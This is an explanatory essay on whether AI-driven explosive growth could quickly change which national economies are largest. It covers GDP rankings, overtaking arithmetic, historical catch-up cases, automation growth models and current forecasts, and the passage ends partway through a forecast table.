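# Could AI-driven growth quickly change which national economies are largest?

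## What would it take for one national economy to overtake another?

The ranking of the world's largest national economies usually changes slowly. The United States has held first place at market exchange rates for more than a century, and China took 32 years, from 1978 to 2010, to climb from ninth to second. Such changes happen when one country's output grows a few percentage points a year faster than another's for decades. Some economists and AI researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could raise growth from a few per cent a year to 20 per cent or more. If one large country reached such growth rates well before the others, the ranking could change within years.

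The question has recently moved from research blogs into government. In January 2026 the Council of Economic Advisers (2026), which advises the US president, asked in *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* whether AI might bring a second "Great Divergence". Historians use that name for the period when the industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The Council considered today's specialised AI and mostly left aside more general systems, which would matter most. Forethought (2025), a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, considered those systems in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, a post that its author calls speculative.

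Global growth has also become concentrated in fewer countries. Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) calculated in October 2026 that 32 countries account for 95 per cent of it, down from 54 in April (*Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns*, Fortune, 2026). They attributed the shift partly to demand for AI equipment and partly to the energy shock from the Iran war.

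Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. Cost matters for growth because firms have little reason to use a system that costs more than the workers it would replace. Definitions of AGI vary. The Council of Economic Advisers describes it as a hypothetical AI that can perform all the intellectual tasks humans can, and adds that some writers require only many of them. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Explosive growth means growth about ten times faster than in today's rich economies, and many writers set the threshold at 30 per cent a year.

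AI could be transformative without causing explosive growth. The Industrial Revolution transformed Britain even though its economy grew by only about 2 per cent a year. Even AGI does not guarantee explosive growth. Forethought thinks a large acceleration is likely but acknowledges that most economists do not expect one. By contrast, the Council cites a 2001 model by the economist Robin Hanson in which growth reaches 45 per cent a year once machines can do every human task.

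### Two rankings of the same economies

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of everything produced inside a country in a year, whoever owns the producers. A Japanese-owned car factory in Kentucky therefore adds to American GDP. To avoid counting the same work twice, statisticians include only final goods and services, so they count the car but don't add the steel in it separately.

Each country measures GDP in its own currency, so comparing GDPs requires a conversion. The simplest method uses market exchange rates. The alternative, purchasing power parity (PPP), adjusts for how much money buys in each country. According to *GDP per capita at purchasing-power parity by economy*, from the Austrian research institute WIFO, statisticians compare the price of the same basket of goods and services in each country with its price in the United States, and use those relative prices in place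 of exchange rates. The prices come from the International Comparison Program, a World Bank survey.

The table lists the ten largest economies in 2026 on both measures, with data from the October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* database (2026). A country's share of world output is its GDP divided by the combined GDP of all countries.

| Rank | Market exchange rates | $ trillion | Share of world | PPP | International $ trillion | Share of world |
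|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | United States | 32.64 | 25.5% | China | 44.55 | 19.9% |
| 2 | China | 21.55 | 16.8% | United States | 32.64 | 14.6% |
| 3 | Germany | 5.47 | 4.3% | India | 19.19 | 8.6% |
| 4 | Japan | 4.34 | 3.4% | Russia | 7.54 | 3.4% |
| 5 | United Kingdom | 4.27 | 3.3% | Japan | 7.32 | 3.3% |
| 6 | India | 4.06 | 3.2% | Germany | 6.55 | 2.9% |
| 7 | France | 3.55 | 2.8% | Indonesia | 5.48 | 2.4% |
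| 8 | Russia | 2.86 | 2.2% | Brazil | 5.27 | 2.3% |
| 9 | Italy | 2.70 | 2.1% | United Kingdom | 4.78 | 2.1% |
| 10 | Brazil | 2.65 | 2.1% | France | 4.76 | 2.1% |

The United States leads by about 51 per cent at market exchange rates, and China leads by about 36 per cent at PPP. Both statements are correct. A dollar changed into yuan buys roughly twice as much in China as it does in America, and changed into rupees it buys almost five times as much in India, which is why India stands sixth in one ranking and third in the other. Market rates are the better guide to what a country can buy from abroad, such as oil or advanced chips. PPP is the better guide to the volume of goods and services that a country turns out at home. (Neither is much help if AI makes whole classes of goods nearly free, a difficulty that belongs with the question of power.)

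Market-rate rankings also change for reasons unrelated to production. At market rates, the American economy was 2.5 times the size of China's in 2010 and 1.4 times its size in 2020. By 2025 the ratio had risen to almost 1.6, even though Chinese output had grown faster throughout, because American prices had risen much faster than Chinese prices and the exchange rate had not offset the difference. In its projections, the IMF assumes that real exchange rates stay at their August 2026 level, so a large currency movement would change the figures in the left half of the table even if output did not change.

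Small changes can reorder economies that are close in size. Japan's lead over the United Kingdom is under 2 per cent, and its lead over India is about 7 per cent. Both countries should pass Japan as early as 2027, according to the IMF projections in The New Indian Express' *India expected to overtake Japan as world's 4th largest economy in 2027* (2026). Such changes in the middle of the ranking can happen without AI, but a change at the top would take more because the gap between first and second place is wide.

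### How long overtaking takes

The growth differential is the difference between two countries' yearly growth rates. If it is zero, an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times the size, however fast both grow. To catch up, the smaller economy has to grow faster than the larger one for long enough to close the gap.

How long is that? Let the larger economy be R times the size of the smaller one today. Let the smaller grow at a yearly rate g1 and the larger at g2. After t years the smaller economy has multiplied by (1 + g1)^t and the larger by (1 + g2)^t. They are equal in size when

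(1 + g1)^t = R × (1 + g2)^t

Taking logarithms of both sides and solving for t gives the overtaking time:

**t = ln(R) / (ln(1 + g1) − ln(1 + g2))**

Suppose R is 1.5, close to the ratio of American to Chinese GDP at market exchange rates. The IMF expects growth in 2026 of 4.5 per cent in China and 2.3 per cent in the United States. If both rates lasted, and prices and exchange rates did not affect the comparison, China would catch up after about 19 years. If China grew by 10 per cent a year and the United States by 3 per cent, it would take about 6 years. If China grew by 20 per cent instead, it would take under 3. For this value of R, when the difference in growth rates is small, the number of years is roughly 40 divided by that difference in percentage points. This gives 18 years for the first case, but it underestimates the time when growth is very fast.

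The actual ratio at market rates is 1.515, which adds a few months to the slowest case and almost nothing to the others. The next table uses the actual figures for 2026 and includes a case in which the United States is the fast-growing country, since at PPP it is the one that has to catch up. The last column shows how long it would take the American economy to become as large as all the others combined.

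| Growth of the fast country / everyone else | China passes the US (market rates) | The US passes China (PPP) | The US produces half of world output (market rates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5% / 2.3% | 19.5 years | 14.6 years | 50 years |
| 10% / 3% | 6.3 years | 4.7 years | 16 years |
| 20% / 3% | 2.7 years | 2.0 years | 7 years |
| 30% / 3% | 1.8 years | 1.3 years | 4.6 years |

In the formula, catch-up time depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the two economies' sizes, so a large gap protects the leader less than one might think. The American economy is 7.6 times the size of the British one, but if Britain grew at 20 per cent a year and America at 3 per cent, Britain would catch up in about 13 years. That is roughly five times as long as China would need, rather than fifteen or twenty times.

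The growth differential also has to last, because overtaking depends on the total gain built up over the years. A short burst may not be enough. If China grew at 20 per cent for two years while the United States grew at 3, and the United States then matched China's rate, the American economy would still be about 12 per cent larger, and would stay so. With a third year of head start, China would finish about 4 per cent ahead. Predicting the ranking therefore requires knowing both how fast the leader would grow and how long it would take the other country to match that rate.

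### What the historical record looks like

To compare economies over centuries, economists rely on Angus Maddison's estimates of GDP for most of the world back to the year 1. The Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *Maddison Project Database 2023* continues this work for 169 countries. The early figures are rough because researchers estimate income per head from limited evidence, then multiply it by an estimate of the population. The results also depend on the choice of price benchmark, a problem Bolt and van Zanden discuss at length in *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy*. The long-run figures below are Maddison's own, in 1990 prices, and are accurate enough to show roughly how many decades a change took.

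Britain produced about 1 per cent of world output in 1500, 3 per cent in 1700, 5 per cent in 1820 and 9 per cent in 1870. Over those 370 years, its economy grew about 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the world average. Even between 1820 and 1870, when steam power and railways spread through the country, the gap was only a little over 1 point.

The American economy took about 50 years to catch up with Britain's. In 1820 the British economy was almost three times as large, and by the early 1870s the two were level. Over that half-century American output grew by about 4.2 per cent a year, just over 2 points faster than British output. Much of that difference came from the growth of the American population, which quadrupled. The United States did not pass the British Empire as a whole until about 1916.

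China's rise was far quicker. It produced about 2 per cent of world output at PPP in 1980 and produces almost 20 per cent now. In 1991, its GDP at PPP first exceeded $1 trillion and American GDP first exceeded $6 trillion. China then passed Germany in 1994, Japan in 1999 and the United States in 2014, according to Statistics Times. To close a gap of nearly six to one in 23 years, China's economy had to grow faster than America's by an average of between 7 and 8 percentage points a year.

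Even the date of that last overtaking is uncertain. Project Syndicate's *Who Has the World's Largest Economy?* reports that the World Bank's price survey first put China ahead of the United States for 2017, by half a per cent ($19.617 trillion against $19.519 trillion). Depending on the price data, the largest change of rank in recent history happened in 2014 or around 2017, and economists could establish it only afterwards.

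An economy's share of world GDP can fall even while its output grows. The Council of Economic Advisers notes that the European Union's share fell from 27 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 2025. The 14 per cent matches the IMF's PPP figures; at market rates the share is still about 18 per cent. The EU's share halved over 45 years because its economy grew about 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly than the world average. The Indian subcontinent's share had earlier fallen further but much more slowly, from 24 per cent in 1700 to 7.5 per cent in 1913, while its output more than doubled.

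| Change | Period | Years | Growth differential per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain's share of world output, 1% to 9% | 1500–1870 | 370 | +0.6 points over the world |
| United States draws level with Britain | 1820–early 1870s | about 50 | +2 points over Britain |
| China draws level with the United States (PPP) | 1991–2014 | 23 | +7 to 8 points over the US |
| EU's share of world output, 27% to 14% | 1980–2025 | 45 | −1.5 points against the world |

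Growth of 20 per cent against 3 is a differential of 17 percentage points, more than twice what China managed. More importantly, China grew quickly by adopting technology that richer countries had already developed, and it had a long way to catch up. The AI scenario, at least where the United States leads, concerns a frontier economy, meaning one that already uses the most productive technology available and so has nobody to copy. Britain is the only case on this list of a technological leader pulling away from the rest, and its differential was the smallest of the gains. All the fast gains were made by countries that were catching up. That does not make a fast gain by a leader impossible, since machines that do research and build more machines would also be new, but the case for a rapid change has to rest on growth theory rather than precedent.

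### A wider gap, a new order, or one dominant economy

Discussions of AI and national power often conflate three very different outcomes: the leading economy pulls further ahead without any change in the rankings, a smaller economy overtakes a larger one, or a single country comes to produce most of the world's output. A burst of growth can lead to any of these, depending on which countries experience it, how long it lasts and how output is converted into a common currency.

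If the United States grew at 20 per cent a year from 2026 while all other countries grew at 3 per cent, the ranking of the largest economies at market exchange rates would not change. After five years, however, the American economy would be more than three times the size of China's, up from one and a half times, and the American share of world output would have risen from 25 to 42 per cent. At PPP, the United States would pass China just after the end of the second year. It would produce more than all other countries combined after about seven years at market rates, and after between eleven and twelve years at PPP.

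If China were instead the fast-growing country, its economy would pass that of the United States at market exchange rates in under three years. At purchasing power parity (PPP), China's economy is already the world's largest, so faster growth would only extend its lead. China would reach half of world output after nine or ten years, depending on the measure.

Producing most of the world's output is by far the hardest of these outcomes, and no country has done it. The highest shares in Maddison's estimates are about a third, for India in the year 1 and China in 1820, when a country's share of output mostly followed its share of population. Forethought considers a more extreme outcome, in which the leading country produces over 99 per cent. If the United States grew at a steady 20 per cent a year and the rest of the world at 3 per cent, it would take 37 years to reach that share. Forethought's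 argument that it could happen sooner relies on superexponential growth, in which the yearly growth rate itself keeps rising.

Forethought uses Britain's history to argue that one country could produce more than half of world GDP. It estimates that Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and that a similar increase would give the United States about 70 per cent. Multiplying the current US share of 25 per cent by eight would give an impossible 200 per cent, so the estimate works only if the eightfold increase applies to the ratio of US output to the rest of the world's. That ratio would rise from 1:3 to 8:3.

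The historical comparison is less reliable than the arithmetic. On Maddison's figures, Britain's rise was eightfold only if counted from 1500, about two and a half centuries before the Industrial Revolution began. Counted from 1700, it was about threefold, and the same calculation then gives the United States slightly more than half of world output. That would still be a larger share than any country has ever had, but Britain's threefold rise took 170 years.

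## How could AI make an economy grow by 20 per cent a year or more?

Economists describe output as the joint product of capital and labour. Capital is everything people have made in order to produce other things, such as machines, factories, roads and computers. Labour is the work people do. A common textbook formula combines them like this:

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. The exponent α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital, about one-third in rich economies. If a country doubles both its machines and its workforce, output doubles, but doubling only the machines raises output by 26 per cent, because 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. Doubling the machines again adds another 26 per cent but costs twice as much. Similarly, a haulage firm with ten drivers can use an eleventh lorry as a spare, but a twentieth would be idle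 most of the time.

Because machines wear out, these diminishing returns eventually stop the stock of machines from growing. The cost of replacing worn-out machines rises in proportion to the number of machines, while output rises more slowly, so replacement eventually takes up everything the country invests. After that, output can grow only if the workforce grows or technology improves. Technology has made labour in rich countries about 2 per cent more productive each year since the Industrial Revolution, according to *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review of the models in this field by Trammell and Korinek (2023). Saving more raises a frontier economy's growth only temporarily, because investment can add machines but not workers.

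### When machines can do the work

Now suppose that machines can do every job. A country that builds more capital then also adds to its workforce, as if each new lorry came with a driver. Output becomes proportional to the amount of capital, and the economy grows at the rate

**growth = s × A − d**

where s is the share of output that the country reinvests, A is now the output that one unit of capital yields in a year, and d is the fraction of capital that wears out each year.

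In an economy with $3 of capital for every $1 of yearly output, roughly the ratio in rich countries today, A (yearly output per dollar of capital) is one-third. If 5 per cent of the capital wears out each year and the country reinvests half of its output, it grows by 0.5 × 0.333 − 0.05, or 11.7 per cent a year. If it reinvests only a fifth, closer to what rich countries do now, it grows by 1.7 per cent. Growth of 20 per cent requires reinvesting three-quarters of output, and even reinvesting everything gives only 28 per cent. Full automation removes the limit on growth, but the growth rate still depends on how much people are willing to reinvest and how much each unit of capital produces.

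In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model how much households would reinvest by having them weigh consumption now against consumption later. They assume that a unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year and that 10 per cent of capital wears out annually. Once machines can do everything, investment keeps earning high returns however much capital there is, so the households end up saving 56 per cent of their income. The formula then gives growth of 0.56 × 0.5 − 0.10, or 18 per cent a year. The final rate is the same whether full automation takes 20 years or 5, but it depends heavily on the productivity of capital. If a unit of capital produced only a third of a unit of output, the economy would grow by about 10 per cent a year, even though households would save slightly more of their income.

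Trammell and Korinek find that automating production sharply raises growth under almost any standard assumptions, even without automating research. If each generation of machines is also better than the last, the growth rate itself keeps rising, which is called superexponential growth.

Natural resources could weaken this result, because nobody can build more land. Trammell and Korinek treat land and minerals as an input that earns a fixed 5 per cent of income. Growth then settles at the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that goes to inputs the economy cannot produce more of. Today that share is about two-thirds and goes mostly to labour, so technological progress of 1 per cent a year supports growth of 1.5 per cent. After automation, only the 5 per cent earned by natural resources remains, and the same progress supports growth of 20 per cent. If machines could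 not economise on some resource at all, growth would eventually stop, but Trammell and Korinek think such a limit is a long way off. People use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight brings it to Earth.

The 45 per cent growth that the Council of Economic Advisers cites comes from Robin Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), one of the earliest models of this kind. Hanson deliberately assumes that returns diminish even when every input grows together, so copying machines is not enough by itself to produce this growth. The model also relies on the cost of computing halving every two years. While computers only assist people, they account for 2 per cent of production and the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year. Once they can replace people, they account for 27 per cent and the economy grows by 45 per cent a year, doubling every 18 months.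 If people keep jobs worth 5 per cent of output, perhaps because customers prefer a human waiter, the economy doubles every 27 months.

Nearly all of the acceleration in Hanson's model depends on computers continuing to get cheaper. If their cost stopped falling, the model's formula would give growth of about 4.3 per cent after full automation, the same as before it. Korinek and Suh's result does not depend on falling computer costs, but it does require households to save more than half of their income. An objection to one model therefore does not necessarily apply to the other.

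### Automating one task at a time

Machines will take over jobs gradually, so *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) divides production into many tasks, all of them necessary. Machines can do some of the tasks, only people can do the others, and the share machines can do grows over time. When the number of human tasks halves, twice as many workers are available for each remaining one. In this model, automation raises labour productivity, as better tools have always done, and an economy can automate most of its tasks while growing at a familiar pace.

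How fast it grows depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers and buyers can make do with less of one thing by using more of another. If the elasticity is zero, they need everything in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. If it is above 1, they can largely replace what is scarce with what is plentiful. Economists who worry about bottlenecks put it below 1 for broad groups of tasks. As long as capital accumulates fast enough to do the newly automated tasks, growth is

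growth = yearly rate at which human tasks disappear / (1 − elasticity)

With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year gives growth of 2 per cent, roughly as in the past century, and automating 9 per cent gives 18 per cent. On Korinek and Suh's figures, growth cannot exceed 18 per cent because capital cannot accumulate any faster. After ten years of automating 9 per cent a year, people would still be doing about 40 per cent of the tasks they did at the start. Very fast growth can therefore begin well before automation is complete, but it lasts only while automation is several times faster than in the past.

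### When growth also speeds up research

AI could improve technology as well as make goods. Automating research alone may raise growth less than one would expect, because ideas become harder to find as a field advances. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that research effort must grow by about 3 per cent to improve technology by 1 per cent. Using that estimate, Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI automated research but people still had to do the work of production, long-run growth would rise only from a third to a half of the rate of population growth.

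A temporary burst could still be large. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as the world employs, if the software were as efficient as the human brain.

The effect is much larger if AI also does part of the work of production. Better technology raises output, some of the extra output pays for more computers, and the computers do more research. Whether this loop gains or loses strength depends on a comparison that two equations make precise:

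Y ∝ A × K^α

growth of A ∝ K^ξ / A^β

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The exponent α measures how much capital contributes to production, ξ measures how much it contributes to research, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If capital grows in line with output, the first equation makes K proportional to A^(1/(1−α)). Putting that into the second gives

growth of A ∝ A^(ξ/(1−α) − β)

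If ξ/(1−α) is larger than β, the exponent is positive, so better technology leads to faster technological progress and growth is superexponential. If the ratio is smaller than β, each round of the loop is weaker than the last. Automation raises both ξ and α, and both changes increase the ratio. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) derives the same kind of threshold. Growth can accelerate when returns are increasing and reinvestment can multiply every input, but the acceleration can end if a single input stops growing.

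Suppose AI does the same fraction of tasks in production and in research, and capital's share of income starts at one-third. With Bloom and colleagues' economy-wide estimate of returns to research, the loop gains strength only after AI does two-thirds of the tasks. But these returns differ greatly between industries. In semiconductors, efficiency has grown about five times as fast as the research workforce. If returns were that high everywhere, the loop would gain strength after AI did about 12 per cent of the tasks.

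In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) extend this condition to an economy with several research sectors, where progress in one makes research in others more productive. Growth becomes superexponential if the combined feedback through technology and research funding outweighs the rising difficulty of finding ideas. According to their shorter account, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, AI would have to do only 13 per cent of tasks in every sector to cross this threshold, and 8 per cent would double the growth rate. Automating a task in computer hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far towards the threshold as automating a task in ordinary production.

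Davidson and colleagues also simulate an economy in which AI does all research on software and 5 per cent of the tasks elsewhere. Output in the simulation becomes infinite within six years. No real economy can do that, but the result suggests how quickly growth could accelerate before something outside the model stopped it. The 13 per cent and six-year figures both depend on the assumption that plenty of machine work can make up for a shortage of human work. Davidson and colleagues find that with such bottlenecks, growth is superexponential only if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. Even without bottlenecks, an economy just past the threshold might take decades to reach fast growth.

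### How quickly could machines build more machines?

These models treat capital as a single good, and their results depend heavily on how much output each unit of it yields. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, replaces that one number with detailed data on American industry. Binder assumes AGI that can also control robots, but no other new technology and no new ideas, and asks how fast an economy could grow just by copying its factories, power stations and robots.

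The data come from the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. The entry for aluminium, for instance, shows how much ore, electricity and machinery a dollar's worth of aluminium requires. The economist Wassily Leontief developed such tables in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950. His projection was within a couple of percentage points of the actual figure. The latest detailed set is for 2017.

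The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. Part of each industry's output goes to other industries as materials, and part replaces worn-out equipment. The rest can become new equipment. Suppose that for every $1 of yearly output, an industry uses 45 cents of materials and 5 cents of replacements, and needs $1 of equipment. Reinvesting the remaining 50 cents lets it grow by 50 per cent a year. For hundreds of industries that supply one another, the calculation finds the highest rate at which they can all grow together, and the mix of industries that makes it possible.

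Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026) adds two industries to the tables, one that makes robots and one that sells computing. A robot that costs $30,000, works around the clock and replaces labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself in about six weeks. The resulting economy doubles its physical output roughly once a year. Tables for other advanced economies give similar rates. The paper also shows how the result changes as the calculation becomes more realistic. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

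| Assumption | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| All output reinvested, factories keep today's hours | 75% | 15 months |
| Factories run at the pace of a national emergency | 120% | 10 to 11 months |
| Mining and energy need more capital, and construction takes time | 80% | 14 months |
| People consume part of the output | 38% | 26 months |

This is much faster than the 28 per cent growth in the simple example, where everything was reinvested. A little of the gap comes from compounding within the year, but more comes from the type of capital and how much it is used. The average dollar of capital in a rich country produces about 33 cents of output a year, but much of that capital is houses, shops, offices and hospitals, which do not help to build machines. Binder's fastest-growing economy has few of these and consists mostly of machinery, metals, construction and energy, where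 a dollar of capital produces far more. Most factories also stand idle for part of the week, and robots could keep them running. Today's economy, by contrast, consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, partly because there would be no workers for extra factories.

Some of Binder's assumptions matter more than the article suggests. It calls the effect of a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and computing insignificant, but in the detailed calculation such a rise lengthens the doubling time from about 15 months to just over two years. Expanding the capital stock fourfold would also use up most of the remaining oil reserves, and an economy that ran on solar power, batteries and nuclear plants instead would take closer to two years to double. On the other hand, Binder keeps production methods that suit expensive human workers. *The AI industrial explosion part 3* lets factories choose methods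 that suit cheap labour, including some from as early as 1947, and puts the doubling time at four to eight months. That estimate is less certain because it extrapolates from small differences in wages to an enormous one.

Growth would be much slower in the first years, because today's economy does not have the fast-growing mix of industries. In *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, Binder works out the quickest way to reach that mix while keeping people's consumption at its present level. Machinery and metals double within months, since the country makes little of either compared with what rapid growth would need. Electricity and other utilities take longest, so Binder uses them as a measure of the whole economy. At today's operating hours, they first double in 4.3 years (about 17 per cent a year), then in another 1.9 years (44 per cent) and then in another 1.5 (59 per cent). Faster operation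 shortens the first doubling to 2.4 years, but construction delays and a plausible level of saving lengthen it to between four and five years.

Even on these optimistic assumptions, growth would average less than 20 per cent a year for the first few years after machines became able to do all human work. Prices of physical goods would probably rise during that time because investors would be competing for machinery and construction workers.

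Binder measures physical output and does not convert it into GDP. If machines make goods almost free, a thousandfold increase in those goods may add little to their total value. An economy could double its steel, electricity and robots every year while its GDP grew much more slowly.

### What if some work stays with people?

The main objection to explosive growth is that production can go only as fast as its slowest necessary part. Economists often call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who noticed that services such as live music become relatively expensive as manufacturing becomes more efficient. Aghion, Jones and Jones conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

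A calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that people keep doing tasks worth 30 per cent of spending, that the number of people doing them does not change, that the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and that machines do more and more of everything else.

| Increase in the automated tasks | Increase in total output | Share of spending on human tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 30% |
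| 2-fold | 1.5-fold | 46% |
| 10-fold | 2.7-fold | 81% |
| 100-fold | 3.3-fold | 98% |

However much the machines produce, output can rise by at most 1/0.3, or 3.3-fold, because the automated goods become so cheap that almost all spending goes to the work that people still do. This limits the level of output, so it rules out permanent explosive growth but not a short burst. An economy growing at 20 per cent a year would take between six and seven years to reach 3.3 times its original size, although in practice growth would slow near the limit. Such an increase would be more than enough to close the present gap between the Chinese and American economies if it happened in only one of them.

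The ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity. With the same 30 per cent left to humans, output can rise by only about half at an elasticity of 0.25, but more than 120-fold at 0.8. At 1 or above, there is no ceiling.

Charles Jones, a Stanford growth economist who developed the task model with two others, calls the hard-to-automate tasks "weak links". The standard example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which was destroyed by a failed rubber seal in 1986 although nearly everything else worked. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. The history of computing supports his argument. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his estimate that an ordinary desk now holds roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best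 machines of the early 1970s. American growth stayed at about 2 per cent a year throughout. Software accounts for about 2 per cent of American GDP, so on the same reasoning an unlimited supply of it would make the country only about 2 per cent richer.

Computers got faster at calculation for fifty years but still could not do most of the other things that office workers do. This history is good evidence that enormous progress in a few tasks does not transform an economy, but it is weaker evidence about AGI, which by definition could do all cognitive tasks.

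Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use the historical record to estimate how much automation contributes to growth. They find that the productivity of machines at individual tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of people. An economy therefore gains whenever it moves a task from people to machines. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk by the two economists, reports that such automation accounts for about half of past growth. If automation has driven growth for decades without accelerating it, an acceleration would require automation to go faster than before.

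Binder has two replies to the bottleneck objection. The first is that workers displaced by machines can move to tasks that still need people, whereas the calculation above leaves them idle. Suppose wages make up 60 per cent of spending today and machines take over half of that work. If the displaced workers all move to the remaining human tasks, they double the labour available there, and the ceiling rises from 3.3-fold to 6.7-fold. In Binder's more extreme case, people must still do one task in 20. With the entire workforce doing those tasks, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers, even if machines could not substitute for the remaining work at all. But lorry drivers and accountants would have to become good at whatever machines cannot do. Moving workers will help much less if the last tasks need rare skills, or if customers want particular people to do them.

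Binder also replies that automation would continue, and that engineers would probably have automated the last tasks by the time production had grown 20-fold. Growth models cannot confirm this judgement about technology. In these models, with an elasticity of 0.5, the economy would have to automate about 10 per cent of the remaining human tasks every year to sustain growth of 20 per cent.

Some tasks that could hold back consumption, such as babysitting and singing, are not needed to make more machines. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines can make more machines without human help but still need people to make consumer goods. The stock of machines then grows very quickly, while consumption can remain tied to the supply of labour. Binder could be right about such an economy's factories and Jones about its living standards.

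*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes simulations that test how much several obstacles together would slow growth. The simulations use GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI that combines a standard growth model with estimates of how computing power turns into automation. In the default version, where the elasticity of substitution is about 0.6, growth exceeds 20 per cent a year when AI can do 30 per cent of tasks, and passes 30 per cent when it can do between 50 and 70 per cent. Potlogea and Ho then added three obstacles: AI developers captured only part of the value of their research and so invested less, investors were unsure how much AI would ever be able to automate, and displaced workers could not move to other tasks at all. The last of these rules out Binder's first reply. With all three in place, growth was still 12 per cent when AI could do 40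 per cent of tasks, but it became explosive only around full automation.

The GATE results are best read as a comparison between scenarios. The default version predicted growth of 23 per cent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves considered extremely unlikely. It also implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, fifty times the $500 billion of the largest announced project. The high growth at 30 per cent automation cannot last unless automation continues. In the simple task model, with GATE's elasticity and displaced workers free to move, automating 30 per cent of tasks and then stopping could raise output at most about 2.5-fold, the equivalent of five years of growth at 20 per cent.

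The disagreement therefore depends mainly on how quickly machines will take over all the tasks that still need people. If machines can do everything needed to build more machines, the bottleneck argument does not rule out explosive growth of physical output. If people must still do a substantial share of the necessary work for decades, growth might surge for a few years but would then slow. The elasticity of substitution determines how much the remaining human work limits growth, and nobody has measured it for changes this large.

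In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, growth depends heavily on the speed of automation. In one case, cited in Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), output is only 4 per cent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion might become visible some time after 2100. In the fastest case, machines improve at every task as quickly as computer chips have improved at calculation, and growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor accepts much of the reasoning but expects automation to come sooner, and so predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by then.

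## What do forecasts and national accounts show so far?

Most published estimates put AI's contribution to growth over the next decade between 0.1 and just over 1 percentage point a year. That is far below the rates in growth models of full automation. The American national accounts show enormous spending on data centres, but so far only faint signs of an effect of AI on productivity.

### Estimates that add up tasks

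*The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, gives the lowest well-known estimate of AI's effect on total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of labour and capital combined. The estimate rests on a theorem by the economist Charles Hulten. When businesses find a cheaper way to do something, TFP across the economy rises by the share of GDP affected times the fraction of cost saved. For example, a 10 per cent saving on an activity that makes up 1 per cent of GDP raises TFP by 0.1 per cent.

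Acemoglu starts from an estimate that AI could help with about 20 per cent of the work in the American economy. A study of computer vision had found that automation would pay for itself in 23 per cent of the cases where it was technically possible, so Acemoglu assumes that businesses will use AI for 4.6 per cent of all work within ten years. Early experiments with chatbots found an average saving of 27 per cent in labour costs, which comes to about 14.4 per cent of all costs once capital is included. The gain is then

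0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066

or about two-thirds of 1 per cent over the whole decade. Businesses would also invest a little more, which brings the increase in GDP to about 1 per cent.

The multiplication is reasonable for small changes, but the result can be no better than its inputs. The savings figures are based on 2023 chatbots, and the calculation assumes that the list of tasks AI can help with stays fixed for ten years.

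Other economists have made similar calculations with larger inputs. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of them. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used estimates of what GPT-4, a 2023 model, could do when combined with other software. Their result was 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, depending on how many businesses adopt AI and how many tasks they can profitably automate. Filippucci, Gal and Schief, economists at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), modelled each industry separately and allowed for slow-moving industries to hold back the rest. They estimated 0.25 to 0.6 points. A later OECD range of 0.4 to 1.3 points is for labour productivity, or output per hour of work, in countries with many jobs that AI can affect. Labour productivity usually rises by more than TFP because workers also get more equipment.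 The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania, estimates a gain of 1.5 per cent by 2035, which is closer to Acemoglu's estimate.

The IMF estimates that AI could raise global growth by about half a percentage point a year over the next decade, its managing director wrote in *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026). The table converts each estimate into extra output after ten years.

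| Estimate | Measure | Extra growth per year | Extra output after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | US TFP | 0.07 points | 0.7% |
| Penn Wharton | US GDP | about 0.15 points | 1.5% |
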